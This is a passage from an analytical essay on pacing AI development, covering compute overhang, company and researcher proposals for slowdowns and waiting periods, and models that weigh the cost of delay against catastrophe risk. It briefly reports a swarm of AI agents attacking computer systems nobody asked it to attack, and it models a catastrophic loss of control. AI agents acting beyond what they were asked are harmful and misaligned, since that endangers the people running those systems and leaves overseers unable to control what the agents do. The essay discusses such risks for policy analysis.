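Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of bad faith. In 2023 Altman cited the danger of a hardware overhang as a reason to move fast, but he then rushed to build much more computing hardware, which they think shows that the reason was only an excuse. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI. The 2023 statement recommended short timelines because compute would still be fairly scarce, and OpenAI was helping to make it plentiful, even if chips that a company uses as soon as it gets them aren't strictly an overhang. The criticism is weaker against the overhang argument itself, because Belrose wasn't building data centres and her case for a fast takeoff after a pause doesn't depend on Altman.

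### Compute outside the restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, is more worried about the period while a restraint is still in force. As algorithms improve, any compute that escapes the restraint can achieve more. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had paused, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith adds that governments will find secret research on algorithms much harder to detect than a secret data centre.

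These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the old rate and that the secret project benefits. Carlsmith expects slower progress if a pause takes away researchers and chips for experiments, but notes that AI systems doing research could speed it up. That possibility is no longer just theoretical. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday.

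For these reasons Carlsmith doubts that limits on compute could hold for decades, but he thinks a large coalition of countries could probably make them work for at least a few years, especially if the limits became stricter as algorithms improved. He also prefers lasting restraint, in which developers have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, to a single pause followed by a return to racing.

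Phasing out a pause gradually would also answer much of the overhang objection, since an unused stock does no harm if people draw on it slowly. In the worked example, regulators could end the three-year pause by letting effective compute rise 3.73-fold a year, the same rate as before the pause. Belrose would reply that a phase-out still makes AI progress faster than normal. That is true if the aim is to return to the old trend, but regulators could accept a permanent delay instead. Her other reply, that governments probably won't manage a carefully designed phase-out, is harder to dismiss, because companies and countries have more to gain by breaking the rules when the unused stock is larger.

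### What OpenAI says now

In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI, such as agents that break into computer systems. He didn't mention an overhang, either to defend the 2023 argument or to withdraw it.

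In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a similar idea on the company's behalf. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

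This is only partly a reversal. The 2023 statement also said that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important, and that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of training compute. Wanting to reach powerful AI early is consistent with wanting to go slowly afterwards. But the emphasis has changed, and the compute that was supposed to be scarce no longer is.

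Raising the limits in small steps would partly answer the overhang argument, because capability would then rise gradually. But under a limit on capability alone (the first row of the table), chips and algorithms would continue to improve, and developers could use all of those improvements at once if the agreement broke down. A limit on perplexity would at least cover gains in text prediction from better algorithms, which a limit on compute would allow.

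Even so, a company at the limit might find ways to improve its models' capabilities that perplexity doesn't measure. Any later jump would then be smaller, but only because the limit was failing to hold capability back.

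## Can anyone steer the relative speeds, and should they try?

OpenAI's proposed limits would work only if AI companies can control the pace of development. Critics who raise the steering objection doubt that anyone can, and accelerationists think that nobody should try to.

### What the completion conjecture leaves open

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out the technological completion conjecture, according to which every important capability will eventually arrive unless research stops. He was discussing scientists who say it is futile to cut funding for a dangerous field because somebody else will do the work. He replied that even if the conjecture is true, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funders can influence all of these.

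In the encryption example, the quantum computer and the new encryption both arrive eventually, but it matters a great deal which comes first. The order may even determine whether the conjecture applies, since a technology that ended civilization would also end research.

*Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea, quotes Bostrom's observation that people almost never call an increase in research funding futile, although the same logic applies if foreign researchers will do the work anyway. Scientists may be biased towards research, but a country can also have a selfish reason to fund it. If a technology brings its inventors a small benefit and everybody a larger harm, a country that expects the harm anyway may as well take the benefit. If every country reasons like this, together they cause the harm that each considered inevitable.

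### Do incentives fix the order too?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once the prerequisites exist, economic and military incentives ensure that somebody takes the next step. All three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs.

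They have good evidence that individual inventors matter little. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it two years later.

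But this doesn't fix the order of two inventions when neither depends on the other. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, professional armies and the number zero. The order in which technologies appeared in the two societies supports their case less well. Mesoamericans used zero many centuries before Christian Europe did, but they never smelted iron, which people in Spain had done since antiquity, and steel weapons helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs.

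The essay also deals with two apparent counterexamples. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because other fuels do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Nobody has developed human cloning, but cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Barnett and colleagues conclude that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as they expect AI will.

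If they are right about nuclear power, people can restrain a dangerous technology more easily once they have a good substitute. That is a reason to develop substitutes early, as Sandbrink and colleagues recommend. In a reply, the Cosmos Institute calls Mechanize's view "technocalvinism" and similarly asks for an AI equivalent of renewable energy.

Barnett and colleagues also accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They end their essay by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change when a technology arrives. If people can change when a capability arrives while safety research continues, they can also change whether the capability or the relevant safety research comes first.

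### A hundred researchers

Simultaneous discovery still suggests that researchers can do little to slow a field by leaving it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on AI safety and 100,000 on capability. The safety field grows by 10% if 100 researchers join it, but the capability field shrinks by only 0.1% if 100 leave, and their employers will probably replace them.

Suppose also that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and that at the original speeds the safety work would take twenty years and the capability work fifteen. The recruits bring the safety work forward by nearly two years, while the departures delay the capability by five or six days. A small group should therefore concentrate on speeding safety up, although in this example the capability still arrives more than three years before the safety work is finished.

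The calculation treats people as the only input. Many safety researchers also need chips and access to the most capable models, and a few companies control both. Those companies could cancel out the gain from new recruits by giving safety research less compute, or far exceed that gain by giving it more.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models this choice and describes it as a quantitative form of differential technological development. A single company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and a regulator can change these shares. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan assumes a 75% probability that this ends in a catastrophic loss of control. Knowledge from safety research reduces the danger at every later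 moment, so early work is especially valuable.

Safety starts with so little compute that moving one percentage point to it from customers raises its budget by a fifth, without delaying capability. Taking the point from capability research instead slows that research by only about 1%, because Gan assumes its pace varies with the square root of its compute.

In the main result, the regulator takes compute from customers and uses it disproportionately early, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

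This supports speeding up safety research rather than slowing down capability research, but the conclusion depends on the starting shares and on safety research not advancing capability. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the better place to take chips from for safety research. Gan notes that in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The model also represents competition only as a deadline, with no competing company, although real companies worry a great deal about their competitors.

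### Who was trying to steer in 2026?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures by July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately moderating how soon developers reach a given level of capability. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

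This is much of the steering objection, and it comes from people with more influence over the speed of AI than almost anyone else. But they face a coordination problem, like the countries in Bostrom's example. If an agreement binds all of them, none can use the excuse that the others will go ahead anyway.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because experimenting on the models of that time was like studying human psychology in bacteria, but he now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

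He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but didn't think the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

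In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from the end of November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted a law to include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the legal waiting period would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's version would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. Anthropic had also put off a large training run by six weeks, which Lifland expected to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they give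 an idea of the scale.

Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing American companies probably isn't enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

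Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic limits would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse American algorithms to steal. How much this helps depends on how much time safety research needs. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, the United States might be able to gain much of that time by itself, but it can't if Lifland is right that the research needs longer.

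### What does a year of delay cost?

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued in a manifesto that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, likewise bases his case on how faster medical progress and economic growth would benefit the billions of people now alive.

The focus on people now alive is important because a seventy-year-old who is ill has a very good reason to want faster progress, even if someone who cares mostly about the distant future has little reason to hurry. Christiano once argued that replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but that in the long run the same things would just have happened a hundred years sooner.

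In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only existing people count. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. A superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing might save most of them. But with eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, so a year of delay that achieved this would save more lives than it lost.

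Bostrom's simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice were now or never, building it would raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. When waiting is possible, each year of delay costs the lives of the 2.5% of people who die during it in the model. But a failed launch would have killed some of them anyway, so at a 20% risk, waiting pays if safety research is lowering the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. Starting from a 20% risk, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

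| Share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Very slow safety research makes waiting nearly useless, and very fast research finishes most of the job quickly. The longest waits come in between.

However, the model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8% of the people alive. With a 0.8% death rate, the best wait in the third row rises from 2.6 years to a little over four. Counting future generations would lengthen the wait further, but Bostrom left that perspective for later work.

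The critic who wrote *full speed ahead* calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent, but the label describes only half of his view. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He often finds that a pause of months or a few years is best, but he doesn't derive a policy from the models because nobody fully controls the timing.

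In 2002, too, he had favoured getting superintelligence early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point, and that having it before nanotechnology would shorten the period between dangerous nanobots and a defence against them. Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Muehlhauser and Salamon later worried about the order of a different pair of technologies.

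### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue for speed on grounds of survival alone. Some risks last as long as the world stays at a given stage of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a period with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. If this takes 50 years, the chance of survival is about 60%. If all technology advances twice as fast, it takes 25 years, and the chance rises to about 78%. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the 1% annual risk would continue indefinitely.

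Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the danger might rise and then fall as the economy grows. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero. This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress.

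The argument needs two conditions, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner state both. The world must already be on course to become ever safer, and everything that affects the risk must speed up equally. They show what can happen otherwise with an example in which the danger at time *t* is

danger = *A* × *x*, where *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k* and *x* = (1 + *t*)^−2.

Here *A* is technology, which raises the danger, and *x* is protective policies, which improve on a fixed schedule. If *k* is ½, the danger adds up to 2 over all future time, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If someone speeds up technology alone, raising *k* to 1½, the total becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

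Speeding up AI without also speeding up treaties, laws and safety research looks much more like this example than like a balanced acceleration. A commenter in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites Yudkowsky's argument that more people can usefully work in parallel on an unsafe AI than on a safe one, so general growth helps the unsafe kind more. Another commenter there quotes Carl Shulman's objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which treated risk policy as a single decision by the whole world. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries that can't yet make such a decision.

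Other risks come from taking a step, such as testing a new technology for the first time. Taking the same steps sooner doesn't reduce these risks. The later version, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth increases them if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more for safety than changing the speed of research as a whole. Their model offers guidance on the overall speed, and is largely compatible with speeding up some kinds of research and slowing down others.

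### Choosing without much foresight

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in September 2026 that people have too little foresight to sort technologies in advance. Bostrom's 2002 case for early superintelligence is some evidence for this. The nanobots still don't exist, and in 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon were applying the same principle to the dangers of superintelligence.

But poor foresight isn't a reason to speed up either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires that the world is on course to become safer, and someone who can't tell which technologies are dangerous can't be confident of that. Poor foresight is a better reason to choose measures that need less of it, such as a waiting period, when evaluators test a model that already exists and don't have to predict the effects of a whole field over decades.

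Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, without concentrating power. This approach suits a small group well because 100 researchers do more good by joining safety research than by leaving capability research. People still have to recognize which technologies are defensive, which is hard in cases like the missile shield. But a mistaken grant for vaccine research does less harm than a mistaken ban.

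Accelerationists also fear that whoever sorts technologies will end up controlling them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took this concern seriously in 2025. She used the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, in which many people experiment and correct each other's mistakes, and stasis, in which an authority tries to control the outcome. Toner thought that many popular AI safety proposals leaned towards stasis, and wanted her colleagues to look for ones that didn't.

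Some methods of pacing do better than others by this standard. One option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from that research. Companies would still choose which safety problems to study, and outsiders could check and build on the work. Another option would let the government stop a company whose estimated risk was too high. Lifland and colleagues prefer this option in principle but admit it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

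Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects, the authorities might keep the powers they gained to enforce the pause, and the pause itself might become permanent. A company that slows down while it is ahead creates few of these dangers, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. For the same reason, such a pause can't provide the many years Lifland thinks safety research needs.
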